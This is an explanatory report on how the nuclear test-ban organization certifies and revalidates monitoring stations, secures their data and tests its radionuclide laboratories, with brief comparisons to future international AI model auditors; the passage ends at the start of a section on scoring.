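# How the nuclear test-ban organization certifies monitoring stations and rehearses inspections, and what could carry over to AI model auditors

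## The test-ban treaty and the checks built before it is in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. For almost three decades, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna has nevertheless built monitoring stations around the world and certified them against agreed technical requirements. It has also trained people to search for traces of a secret test, but they cannot be sent on a real inspection until the treaty is in force.

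States therefore have a long record of preparing checks before the law that provides for them takes effect. Governments that might want to check each other's AI models are in a similar position, since no treaty provides for such checks. The test ban gives some idea of how much they could prepare without one.

### What the treaty bans and who must ratify it

Each state that joins the treaty promises, in Article I, not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control and may not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The words "any other" cover blasts for civilian purposes, such as digging a canal, which could otherwise serve as a pretext for a weapons test. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the aim is to limit improvements to nuclear weapons and end the development of new types.

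The treaty bans nuclear explosions but not other ways of working on a weapon. Iran's government objected to this narrow scope when it signed, in a declaration reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). But the narrow scope helps verification, because inspectors mainly have to determine whether a nuclear explosion took place, and such explosions tend to leave physical traces.

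A state that signs the treaty becomes a signatory, but it formally consents to be bound only when it ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, as the CTBTO explains on its web page *The Preparatory Commission*. The rule ensures that the treaty cannot take effect without the countries whose restraint matters most, but it also lets any one of them block it.

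Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, lists the nine that have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the position of the United States.

The treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications in October 2026, according to *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) in the Namibian newspaper Namib Times. The CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, on 7 July 2026. Overheid.nl lists Tonga as signing the same day, which raises the number of signatories from 187 to 188. Russia is not among the 179. Tonga's ratification did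 not bring the treaty closer to entry into force, because Tonga is not an Annex 2 state.

A state that has signed the treaty without ratifying it is not free to test. A group of non-governmental organizations pointed out in a joint statement of May 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, that all signatories already have a legal duty to respect the treaty's object and purpose. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council said in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat that purpose.

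This restraint is under strain. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time*. President Trump also accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both countries deny. The treaty's drafters designed on-site inspections for accusations like these, but no state can currently request one.

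### The parts of the verification system

Article IV of the CTBT requires the verification system to work from the day the treaty enters into force. A worldwide network takes many years to build, so the signatories could not wait for the last ratification to start building it. They created a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996, and its staff started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997.

The system has four main parts, which would be used roughly in this order: stations pick up a signal, a data centre works out where it came from, states ask each other for an explanation, and inspectors go and look. The treaty also provides for confidence-building measures, under which states report large chemical explosions, such as mining blasts, that analysts might mistake for a nuclear test.

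The stations belong to the International Monitoring System, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground. Hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. Analysts can use these data to tell that something released a great deal of energy, and where. They generally need radioactive material to show that the source was nuclear, so 80 radionuclide stations collect airborne particles, and half of them also collect certain gases. The laboratories help identify what these stations collect.

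The monitoring network already works. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, according to the CTBTO's page *The International Monitoring System*. North Korea has never signed the treaty, so the network can evidently detect tests without the cooperation of the state conducting them.

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software assembles a first list of events and analysts review it. Signatories receive both the raw data and the finished bulletins. In 2025 the communications network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day. The centre's staff supply the evidence and leave each government to judge whether anyone has broken the treaty.

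The data centre is also running, although its official status is still provisional. The CTBTO plans to bring it into full service in seven phases, with design and planning in the first four. In 2025, experts were still drafting the validation and acceptance plan for the sixth phase.

The next step is consultation, which is weaker until the treaty is in force. Once it is, a state with a suspicion could seek an explanation from the other state, either directly or through the organization. An Executive Council of 51 member states, which does not exist yet, could also take up the concern and ask the suspected state to put things right by a set date. For now, signatories can call an emergency meeting of the Preparatory Commission at short notice after a nuclear test, according to *Navigating the CTBTO* (Mayhew and Höfter, 2024), a brief on how the organization takes decisions. The staff present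 data and the states consult on a response, but the meeting cannot order an inspection.

On-site inspection is the last resort. It is meant to clarify whether someone set off a nuclear explosion in breach of the treaty, and to gather facts that might help identify who did it. States can request an inspection, and the organization can appoint real inspectors, only after the treaty enters into force. The inspectors must be citizens of states that are parties to the treaty.

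Until the treaty is in force, the CTBTO trains surrogate inspectors, experts who act as inspectors in exercises. At the end of 2025 it had 140 people on its roster and another 96 in training, and the two groups came from 74 signatory states. It tests the parts of an inspection together in integrated field exercises, which are simulated inspections that last for weeks. Kazakhstan hosted one in 2008 and Jordan hosted one in 2014. The exercise in Namibia ran from 5 October to 20 November 2026.

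| Part of the system | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring stations and laboratories | Operating provisionally; about nine in ten certified |
| International Data Centre | Operating provisionally |
| Consultation and clarification | Formal procedure unavailable; signatories can meet in the Preparatory Commission |
| On-site inspection | Unavailable; exercises and training only |

### Who decides and who does the work

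The CTBTO does not formally exist yet either, because the treaty will establish it only at entry into force. The body now operating in Vienna is its Preparatory Commission, which uses the same short name. The commission's members are all the states that have signed the treaty, whether or not they have ratified it. China, Russia and the United States therefore help direct the preparations, although they are keeping the treaty out of force.

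The work falls to three bodies. The Commission proper is the assembly of signatories, which sets policy and approves the budget. The Provisional Technical Secretariat is the international staff. It builds and certifies stations, runs the data centre and trains the surrogate inspectors. Between them stands Working Group B, a committee of signatories that deals with everything technical, including the requirements for stations and the draft manuals. (A parallel Working Group A handles money and administration.)

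Working Group B usually meets twice a year, for about ten days at a time. Mayhew and Höfter note that most attendees are technical experts who travel to Vienna for the meetings. The Secretariat's directors brief the group, which discusses the proposals and sends its recommendations to the Commission.

Two decisions from 2025 show how the work is divided. The Secretariat had developed NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that turns raw detections into a list of probable events. It wanted the data centre's analysts to start their review from NET-VISA's output instead of the older program's. A group of waveform specialists heard six presentations on the plan and endorsed it, and Working Group B then accepted the specialists' proposal.

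The other decision was where to hold the next field exercise. Sri Lanka told the signatories in February 2025 that it could not host it. The Secretariat returned to Namibia's 2022 offer and concluded that the site and facilities were still suitable. In May the Commission agreed that the Secretariat should negotiate with Namibia, and in November Namibia's representative announced that the country would host the exercise. The staff did the assessment and the negotiating, but they needed the states' permission before opening talks.

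All these bodies try to decide by consensus, which gives a determined minority a lot of power to delay. But once the treaty is in force, the full conference of member states could settle most matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if a last attempt at consensus failed. The Executive Council could normally do so without that attempt.

The signatories do not fully agree on the purpose of the provisional system. Some say the stations are in place now only so that they can be qualified for later use, and that nobody should pay for their full upkeep until the treaty enters into force. Others reply that neglecting the stations now would cost much more later, and that the network already produces valuable data.

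### How much of the network is certified

Certification is the Secretariat's formal finding that a station or laboratory meets the agreed minimum requirements. A station counts as an operational part of the monitoring system only after it is certified. The CTBTO's annual report lists 307 of the 337 planned facilities, or 91 percent, as certified on 31 December 2025.

| Type of facility | Planned | Certified | Still to certify |
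|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 337 | 307 | 30 |

Progress on the remaining stations is slow. The Secretariat certified only one station in 2025, an infrasound station in China. Of the 28 stations still uncertified at the end of that year, eight were complete and awaiting certification, two were under construction and five were under contract negotiation. Work had not started on the other thirteen.

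The total also makes the system look slightly better than it is. Radioactive noble gases can seep out of an underground test that releases no particles, so they are important for proving that a buried explosion was nuclear. The plan provides for gas-sampling equipment at 40 of the radionuclide stations, and the Secretariat had certified 26 of these systems, or 65 percent. A certificate also does not guarantee that a station is working on a given day. In 2025 the CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped performing their task or were at risk of doing so.

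### Why the case bears on AI auditors

An international AI model auditor, a role that does not yet exist, would be a person or body that examines AI models for several states under an agreement between them. Suppose several governments agreed that no company on their territory may release a model that gives real help in making a biological weapon. An auditor from outside the company would test the model, examine the evidence behind the company's safety claims and report to all the governments on whether those claims hold. States might want to qualify auditors before they agree on a treaty, because the duty to verify would begin the day the treaty took effect and competent auditors take time to find and train. The test-ban signatories started early for the same reason. Governments may also hesitate to sign until they have seen what an audit can detect and how well the auditors keep secrets,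 which they can learn only from practice. The comparison is limited, however, because the CTBTO's staff began with a finished treaty that defined what they had to look for, while anyone qualifying AI auditors today has to guess what a future agreement will require.

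## How a monitoring station is certified

The treaty gives the coordinates of each monitoring station. Before a station can join the network, it needs a site survey, installation, an initial assessment, a period of testing and finally a decision by the Secretariat. The seismic station at Mina, Nevada (PS47) had completed these steps by September 2000. *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes how they prepared it. Sandia is a US government laboratory that helps the operators of US stations meet the requirements.

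### From coordinates to a working station

The treaty gives coordinates for each station, but a survey on the ground determines the exact location and technical design, according to the CTBTO. The Secretariat is responsible for the survey and can hire a government agency, a research institute or a company to do it. At a seismic site, the surveyors measure the background vibration of the ground. At a radionuclide site, they study the weather, the natural radioactivity and any man-made sources nearby. Their results determine where the sensors go, and testers later check the seismometers against the background vibration that the surveyors recorded.

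The CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) budgeted between $40,000 and $130,000 for each survey of a primary seismic site. Working Group B put off new stations in remote areas, where surveys would be difficult and expensive. If a survey finds that a site is noisy, the station may need extra sensors. In Turkey, the group was already considering a different location. For Mina, by contrast, the group expected a quick survey, the equipment was available, and the United States planned to start the installation that year with its own money. The listed cost was $500,000.

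The CTBTO usually hires a contractor through an international tender to install the station, and reviews the work as it proceeds. Some states build the station themselves under an arrangement called reduced assessment. The state pays for construction and can deduct the cost from its CTBTO contribution only in the year after certification, so it has a good reason to finish the job.

Many seismic stations existed before the treaty. Early in the build-up, the CTBTO certified twelve stations within a month, and nine of them were older seismic stations that their operators had upgraded. The ones in Ukraine and Kazakhstan had belonged to the Soviet Union's network for detecting nuclear tests. But an old station can need as much work as a new one. Galindo Arranz's *A Global Network of Hydroacoustic Stations for Monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that three existing hydroacoustic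 stations each needed what was effectively a complete replacement.

### What the station has to achieve

Working Group B's report of 16 May 1997 contains the minimum requirements. The group wanted them in the operational manuals, but only the first conference of the treaty's member states can approve those, so the manuals have remained drafts. The CTBTO's *Operational Manual for Seismological Monitoring and the International Exchange of Seismological Data* (2004) was the tenth revision. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) still gave the 1997 values as the minimum requirements in *CTBTO*, a chapter written mostly by the organization's staff.

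The table shows the main 1997 requirements for a primary seismic station and for a radionuclide station that collects particles.

| | Primary seismic station | Radionuclide particle station |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.02 to 16 cycles per second (hertz) | Gamma rays of 88 to 1,836 kiloelectronvolts |
| Noise or sensitivity | Sensor noise at least 10 decibels below the quietest ground noise at the site | Able to detect 10 to 30 microbecquerels of barium-140 per cubic metre of air |
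| Sampling | At least 40 measurements a second | 500 cubic metres of air an hour, for 24 hours |
| Accuracy | Within 5 percent in amplitude and 5 degrees in phase; clock within 10 milliseconds | Detector resolution better than 2.5 kiloelectronvolts at 1,332 |
| Data availability over a year | At least 98 percent; at least 97 percent on time | At least 95 percent; at most 7 days down in a row and 15 in total |
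| Delay | At most 5 minutes | At most 3 days |

The noise rule for seismometers depends on the site. Ten decibels is a factor of ten in power, so the instrument's own noise may have at most a tenth of the power of the faintest natural shaking at that location. A quiet site therefore needs a better seismometer than a noisy one. (The 1997 table has a "less than or equal" sign here, which would allow a noisier sensor if anyone took it literally. Szekely, Starovoit and colleagues, in *Technical Requirements to Signal Detection at Seismic Stations*, give ten decibels as the minimum margin.)

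A radionuclide station must be able to detect barium-140, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, at 10 microbecquerels per cubic metre of air, or 30 where natural background radiation is high. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, so at the stricter limit a barium atom decays in a cubic metre of air about once every 28 hours. The station can detect so little because it draws 12,000 cubic metres of air through a filter each day, and the barium in that much air would produce a decay roughly every eight seconds.

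To reach this sensitivity, the station collects particles for 24 hours, lets the filter stand for up to 24 hours while short-lived natural radioactivity fades, and then measures it for at least 20 hours. With the full wait and the shortest measurement, this takes 68 hours, four hours less than the three-day limit if that limit runs from the start of collection. If other stations have detected something suspicious, the operator can cut the wait to as little as six hours.

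Some equipment has had to meet different standards or wait longer for certification. An existing auxiliary seismic station, which sends data only on request, needs just 90 percent availability to be certified. Noble gas equipment must be able to detect one millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air. This technology was less mature, and the Secretariat did not certify the first systems until 2010.

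### Checking a sensor

The easiest way to check a seismometer is to put it next to one known to be accurate. Both instruments are exposed to the same ground motion, so any difference between their recordings comes from the instruments. Sandia's engineers used this method to compare the amplitude and timing of a station sensor's recordings with those of a calibrated reference.

If the reference sensor records a ground velocity of 100 nanometres per second at one hertz, the sensor under test must show between 95 and 105. Its wave may also run ahead of or behind the reference by at most 5 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, which is about 14 milliseconds at one hertz and less than one millisecond at 16 hertz. The tester has to repeat the comparison across the whole frequency range, because a sensor that is accurate in the middle of the range can be wrong at the ends.

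A sensor's own noise is harder to measure because even the quietest laboratory floor moves a little. Szekely and colleagues again used two sensors side by side. If the ground motion has power X and both sensors have the same noise power N, each record has a total power of X + N after the tester corrects for the instruments' known responses. The two records have only X in common, because the noise in one sensor is unrelated to the noise in the other.

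The tester then calculates the coherence of the two records, written γ², which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they have nothing in common. Here γ = X / (X + N), and therefore:

N = X (1/γ − 1)

If the ground is as quiet during the test as it ever gets at the station, the sensor passes when N is at most a tenth of X, or 10 decibels below it, which requires a coherence of at least 0.83. At a coherence of 0.90, the noise would be almost 13 decibels below the ground motion and the sensor would pass. At 0.70, the noise would be only 7 decibels below and the sensor would fail.

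Szekely and colleagues tested a seismometer and preamplifier for PS22, the station at Matsushiro in Japan, and found that the pair met the noise rule only below 6 hertz. The required range normally extends to 16 hertz, or to 8 for some sensors in arrays built to detect distant events, so the system fell short either way. The manufacturer's data sheet might not have shown this. The CTBTO tests complete systems as well as their parts because a good seismometer can perform badly with the wrong amplifier or digitizer, the device that turns the seismometer's voltage into numbers.

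Sandia tests digitizers separately. To check the clock, for instance, testers feed in time marks from a satellite navigation receiver and see when the digitizer records them. In one test the error was 46 microseconds, less than 1/200 of the limit.

### How many hours a station can miss

If a primary seismic station must deliver 98 percent of its data, it can lose about 175 hours of data a year, which is 2 percent of 8,760 hours.

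| Requirement | Permitted in a year |
|---|---|
| Primary seismic station, 98 percent of data | 175 hours missing (7.3 days) |
| Primary seismic station, 97 percent on time | 263 hours missing or late (11 days) |
| Radionuclide station, 95 percent of data | 438 hours missing (18 days), but only 360 hours of downtime |
| Existing auxiliary seismic station, 90 percent of data | 876 hours missing (36.5 days) |

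For the radionuclide station, the separate limit of 15 days of downtime is stricter than the percentage requirement. If breakdowns are the only cause of missing data, the station has to deliver about 96 percent of its data.

Late data count differently from lost data. A seismic station must be able to store at least seven days of measurements, or have its national data centre store them. If the satellite link fails for three days, the station uses up 72 of the 263 hours allowed for late data but may lose no data permanently. When the link returns, the station sends the newest data first and then fills in the gap. Coyne and colleagues point out that this gets the live feed back on time as quickly as possible. The link must meet an even stricter standard. The CTBTO's *Fifth workshop IMS operation and maintenance* (2015) gives the requirement for the communications network as 99.5 percent availability,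 which allows about 44 hours of outage a year.

A station can be certified in less than a year, but some stations must first run for at least three months. At the 98 percent rate, a seismic station could lose about 43 hours in that time, so a single two-day failure would exceed the limit. Herrington and colleagues warned that changing a station's configuration during the trial could also delay the evaluation.

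### Why the host state can run the station

Local institutions operate the stations under contract with the CTBTO. This is practical, but a government planning a secret test might control the people who look after the nearest sensors. Working Group B therefore required all stations to protect their data against anyone who might replace real measurements with fake ones.

The main protection is a digital signature. A device at the station holds a private key, which is a secret number, and uses it to calculate a signature that it sends with each block of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the data. The check fails if someone has changed even one measurement on the way to Vienna. Experts in the signatory states can repeat the check on the raw data instead of relying on the Secretariat.

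Primary stations use two data formats. In the newer one, the device signs each sensor's data and then the whole package. Each package also has a sequence number, which helps the data centre notice missing packages. Radionuclide and auxiliary seismic stations usually send their data by email and use a standard method for signing messages.

The system depends on keeping the private key secret. Under the 1997 requirements, no one may know it, not even the station's operators. The key is stored in tamper-resistant hardware that reports any attempt to interfere with it. The CTBTO issues and manages the keys, and its staff must be able to replace a station's key remotely.

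A signature protects data only after the device signs them. Before then, someone could disconnect the seismometer and feed a recording of a quiet day into the digitizer. The digitizer and signing device therefore sit in a protected housing, and sensors alert the data centre when someone opens a vault, borehole or equipment enclosure. Repairs set off the same alerts, but the data centre can check them against the operator's maintenance records.

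Working Group B also wanted commands to be signed. For example, the data centre can send a seismic station a command to calibrate itself, and the station must check that the command is genuine before carrying it out. If the host country sends a command, the data centre should receive a copy. Otherwise an operator could take a sensor out of normal use at a convenient moment and leave no record of why.

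Analysts can also compare stations with each other. If a station should have detected an earthquake but its data show no sign of one, the data may be wrong. At radionuclide stations, the natural radioactivity on the filters fades at known rates, so analysts could probably tell if an old filter had been substituted for a fresh one.

A state could still prevent its own station from detecting explosions. It could run heavy machinery near a seismometer, so that the station sends correctly signed but noisy data. Working Group B acknowledged the problem in 1997 and aimed for adequate protection at a reasonable cost. A state could also switch the station off. The CTBTO in Vienna would notice either one, and other stations would still be recording. The CTBTO can let local operators run the stations without assuming they are honest, because they have few ways to cheat without leaving a trace.

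Data protection caused delays in the early years. Herrington and colleagues reported that the Secretariat had not given operators and manufacturers detailed enough specifications, which made it hard to build equipment that would pass. Suitable equipment was on the market by 2000. Sandia tested the devices for PS47 separately before the station went for certification.

### The rehearsal and the Secretariat's visit

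The initial assessment involves a great deal of paperwork. The Secretariat asks who owns the land, where every sensor is, how the power supply works, what spare parts are on hand and how the staff will repair a fault. It also asks for circuit diagrams, noise measurements, communications licences and calibration schedules. Sandia turned the Secretariat's manuals and guidelines into two checklists, one for the documents and one for the station's compliance. Where possible, it sent them to operators during construction so that the operators could collect the documents as work progressed. Sandia had to keep revising the checklists because the Secretariat kept revising its guidelines.

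While the operator gathered documents, Sandia tested the parts and examined the design for weak points in security and reliability. It also wrote software that received a station's data much as the data centre in Vienna would. The program saved every block of data in a readable form, and engineers searched the files for signs of trouble, such as unusually short blocks, which suggested that the connection had dropped. For PS47, the engineers used the program to check data availability, signatures and the status messages that report a station's condition.

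Sandia then held a mock certification visit. Its engineers compared the diagrams with the actual wiring and the inventory with the equipment, then ran the tests the Secretariat had said it would use. They cut the power to see whether the station recovered, restarted the system, interrupted the satellite time signal and tested the alarms. They also changed the signing key remotely and checked that the station stored its data during a communications failure and sent it later. The operator fixed whatever had gone wrong, and the US Department of Defense sent the finished file, called the Certification Manual, to Vienna.

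Sandia was on the station's side and led the American team during the real visit, so its rehearsal was closer to an internal audit than an independent check. The Secretariat also announced its tests in advance. Advance notice would be a serious weakness if a station only had to perform well for a day, but it matters less for equipment that has already sent data for months, because an operator cannot easily fake a long record of reliable service.

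During the official visit, a certification team from the Secretariat inspects the station and runs whatever tests it wants. The team later sends the operator's government a list of issues, which it may divide into actions required before certification, strong recommendations, requests for information and corrections to the documents. The government replies, and the exchange can continue until the team is satisfied. The team then recommends certification to a separate Certification Group within the Secretariat, which decides and notifies everyone involved.

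The Secretariat may certify a station that "substantially" meets the minimum requirements, according to Herrington and colleagues, who cite the CTBTO's *Procedures for IMS station certification* (1999). A small shortfall therefore need not keep a useful station out of the network. But the two groups that decide whether a shortfall is small both belong to the Secretariat, which also wants the network finished. A significant change to the station after certification can require revalidation.

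### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers the site, the equipment and the flow of data to Vienna. The Secretariat asks about the station staff's experience, but it does not test whether anyone can tell an explosion from an earthquake. Analysts make that judgment, and they can get it wrong even when the station works perfectly.

Working Group B planned separate training and certification for the people who analyse and process station data. In 1997 it expected analysts to need about six months of training and data-processing operators about twelve. Their certificates would show that they were ready for normal duty, but the group had not yet worked out how to award them. Approving the equipment alone would be even less sufficient for AI audits, where interpretation is a large part of the work.

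### Why Crozet took almost 20 years

PS47 received its certificate about three years after Working Group B put it on the group's first installation list. Some stations were faster. The CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified* reports that a French team started building an infrasound station in Madagascar in November 2000 and finished in August 2001. It also reports that the Secretariat made its certification visit the next month.

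The hydroacoustic station HA04, on the Crozet Islands, was at the other extreme. These French islands in the southern Indian Ocean have no airstrip, and the nearest port is almost 3,000 kilometres away. Ships can lay cables there only during a short period in the southern summer, according to *Installation of IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04 Crozet* (2017). In 1997, Working Group B set aside $400,000 for the site survey, more than for any other site on that year's list.

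Contractors first installed the Crozet station in February and March 2000, at about the same time as a station in the Chagos Archipelago built to the same specifications, according to *Installation of new stations in the hydroacoustic monitoring network*. By July 2003, only the Chagos station had its certificate. The Crozet station was later damaged during a repair and in a series of anchoring incidents. *Installing a Hydroacoustic Station at the Crozet Islands* (2012) reports that the engineers had by then concluded that they would have to remove the old equipment and start again with new cables, underwater microphones and a new shore facility.

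They prepared the second attempt more carefully. In February 2016 a team surveyed the seabed to a depth of more than 2,000 metres and found shipwrecks near the planned routes. Whalers had once used the islands, and divers removed over 50 metres of old anchor chain that could have damaged the cables, according to the CTBTO's *Crozet Islands*. The preparation mattered because the underwater equipment is supposed to last at least 20 years without maintenance.

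The cable ship arrived on 20 December 2016, during one of the stormiest Decembers in years. The crew still installed the southern set of three microphones on 23 December and the northern set a week later. *Re-establishment of the IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04, Crozet Islands, France* (Haralabus, Stanley et al., 2017) reports that colleagues in Vienna checked the incoming data during the work and sent daily reports to the ship and the shore team. This allowed them to find faults while the ship was still there to fix them.

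The station received a Provisional Acceptance Certificate on 6 January 2017, which marked the end of installation but did not certify the station. The Secretariat certified it on 19 June, after several more months of testing (CTBTO, 2017). Most of the almost 20 years went into building a station, losing it and building it again.

The network as a whole shows a similar pattern. The Secretariat certified 36 facilities in 2003 alone, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003* (2008). But the number of certified facilities grew by only ten between March 2019 and the end of 2025. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Global Overview* (2019) shows that of the 40 facilities without a certificate in March 2019, nine had been installed, six were under construction, and 25 were at the planning stage.

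## How stations and laboratories keep their certified status

A station that met every requirement when the Secretariat certified it can fall short ten years later, because sensors age, water gets into vaults and manufacturers stop making spare parts. The Secretariat therefore monitors the station's data, has operators recalibrate their instruments and reviews the certificate after a major change. It checks the radionuclide laboratories more closely because their staff have to interpret what they measure, as AI auditors would. Each year it sends the laboratories samples whose contents it knows and grades their answers.

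### Running a certified station

The CTBTO monitors the quality and availability of the data that its local contractors send. In 2025 it helped maintain or repair more than 130 stations, some of them remotely. Under the treaty, host states, not the CTBTO, pay the regular running costs of auxiliary seismic stations. Developing countries often struggle with these costs if the station does not belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have contributed to the upkeep of such stations.

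A station seems to keep its certificate despite an outage. The auxiliary station at Borovoye in Kazakhstan (AS57) resumed operations in 2025, and the CTBTO's annual report also lists it among the certified facilities under renovation.

The communications network missed its 99.5 percent availability target in 2025. Its links were available 96.6 percent of the time, equivalent to about 298 hours of outage in a year, compared with the 44 hours allowed under the target. The CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations, and calculates that availability was 99.6 percent with those stations excluded. The adjusted figure is a fair way to judge the contractor who runs the links, but data from the excluded stations still arrived late or not at all.

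### Calibration

The draft operational manuals require operators to calibrate their instruments regularly. Benoît Doury and Ichrak Ketata told the 2022 assembly of the European Geosciences Union (EGU) that the Secretariat had relied mostly on electrical calibration since 2012. In this method, the operator sends a known current through a coil inside the seismometer. The current pushes the instrument's internal mass much as ground motion would, and the operator compares the output with the expected signal.

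Electrical calibration is convenient, but it mainly shows whether the instrument has changed. *A case study preparing for a station recapitalization* (2025) examines the planned upgrade of PS47, the Nevada station whose certification Sandia helped to prepare. It concludes that electrical calibration can at best give confidence that a seismometer still performs as it did at installation. A sensor that read 7 percent too high from the start could pass every later electrical check and still exceed the 5 percent limit on amplitude error.

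A comparison with a reference sensor would reveal the error. The CTBTO has written CalxPy, a program for such comparisons, and in 2025 it worked on adding it to the standard station software. It also works with the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which maintains the international system of units, so that operators can trace their measurements to recognized standards.

### Revalidation after a major change

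Revalidation is a review of a station's certification after a significant change. Bazarragchaa, Martysevich and colleagues write in *Revalidation process for IMS waveform technologies stations* that a change triggers revalidation if it significantly affects the station's response to a signal, its detection capability or the availability of its data. The CTBTO's annual report adds data quality to this list.

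*Revalidation Process for International Monitoring System Waveform Technologies Stations* (Molero Alonso, Starovoyt and colleagues, 2023) describes who handles a planned change to a station. The Secretariat's engineering section submits the change to a Configuration Management Board, which decides whether the station needs revalidation. When the work is finished, the engineers write a report for the Certification Group. They have to show that the instruments are quiet enough and correctly calibrated, that the station's status signals work, and that it sends its data securely and in the right format. They also update the station's documents and its entry in the CTBTO's database.

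The Secretariat reviews its own work, as it does in a first certification. The engineers also decide which cases reach the board, so a change they consider minor might never get a formal review.

The relocation of the seismic station PS34 at Norilsk in northern Russia is an example of a change that clearly needs one. Bazarragchaa, Martysevich and Bianchi report in *Latest Major upgrades at the IMS seismic stations* that its recording equipment will share a site with an existing radionuclide station, RN55, and its seismometer will go into a new borehole eight kilometres away. The CTBTO invited bids in February 2024 in *Design, Upgrade of Infrastructure and Support Services for IMS Primary Seismic Station*. Only Russian suppliers could apply, and the winner had to obtain the permits and land-use rights. The project was still on the CTBTO's list of unfinished work for 2025.

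The old measurements will be of little use for the new borehole, because the noise limit for a seismometer depends on the site. Engineers will have to measure the background noise again and repeat the calibration. Sharing a site also means that one power failure could take two stations offline. RN55 was already among the stations that needed urgent purchases in 2025.

Renewal now takes far more of the Secretariat's time than first certification. In 2025 it certified one new station but revalidated ten stations and one noble gas system. It worked on 62 replacement or renovation projects at certified facilities and completed 13 of them. Ten of those 13 facilities were also revalidated that year. The CTBTO has put off many replacements by keeping old equipment in service, but it has told the signatories that this cannot go on.

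Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco surveyed station operators and found that most of the systems had been running for more than 16 years and that most of the stations had been revalidated once or never. The rules allow this because they require revalidation after a change, not after a set number of years. The Secretariat therefore depends on calibration and routine data checks to notice a slow decline.

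### How the laboratories qualify

The 16 radionuclide laboratories re-measure samples from the stations. They can confirm or correct a station's result, look for traces that its detector missed, and take over the measurements if the detector breaks down. The CTBTO pays them for each analysis. All 14 certified laboratories are approved for particle samples, and five are also approved for noble gases. According to the CTBTO's 2022 tender documents, the uncertified laboratories at that time were those in Rio de Janeiro and Beijing.

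Certification is based partly on ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories in any field. The Secretariat adds its own requirements. It first drafted them in the CTBTO's *Certification of IMS radionuclide laboratories* (1999) and had revised them ten times by 2025.

Unlike the stations, the laboratories are re-examined on a regular schedule. Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues, in *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network*, report that the Secretariat normally visits each one every three years. It made about 70 such visits in 20 years, including visits for revalidation. Although the laboratories are already certified, a visit usually finds 10 to 20 things to correct, which typically takes the laboratory two to six months.

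### How a test sample is made

The Secretariat has organized proficiency tests with particle samples almost every year since 2000. Uncertified laboratories also take part, which helps them prepare for certification (Inoue, 2017, *Developments in QA/QC for IMS Radionuclide Laboratories*).

An outside contractor makes the samples to requirements set out in the CTBTO's *Provision of Sources for a Proficiency Test Exercises (PTE)* (2022), a tender for the tests from 2023 onwards. The contractor starts with the same filter material that the stations use and adds measured amounts of radioactive substances. For one common type of station, it presses a sheet of 46 by 57 centimetres into a disc five centimetres wide. The contractor has to spread the radioactivity evenly, because a detector would give a different reading if most of it were on one side.

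The contractor prepares 17 nearly identical samples, one for each laboratory and one for the CTBTO. Each should contain about 10 to 15 main radionuclides, which are radioactive forms of elements, with a total activity of at most 5,000 becquerels. The CTBTO chooses the mixture to test particular skills:

- One radionuclide should be close to the limit of what the laboratories can detect.
- At least five should emit gamma rays that can reach the detector together and register as a single, stronger ray. The laboratory will get the amounts wrong unless it corrects for this.
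- The sample should contain zirconium-95, which decays into niobium-95. The ratio of the two reveals how long ago the material was produced. After a real explosion, analysts could use such a ratio to estimate when it took place.

The laboratories receive a description of how the contractor made the samples, but not the certificate that lists the contents. The contractor sends the certificate to the CTBTO within two weeks of dispatching the samples, and must not give any participant information that would be an advantage. But some of the institutions that house the laboratories need to know what is in a radioactive package before they accept it. The contractor may tell the institution but not the laboratory directly, so the secrecy of the test depends partly on people who work for the same employer as the participants.

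Each laboratory reports which radionuclides it found, how much of each, and how uncertain each figure is. It also converts the amounts into concentrations in air, as it would for a real sample, and estimates the age of the material where possible. The Secretariat checks whether reports arrive on time, but the tender gives deadlines only for the contractor, not for the laboratories. For comparison, the laboratories can take seven days to analyze a suspicious sample from a station, according to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*.

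### How the answers are scored

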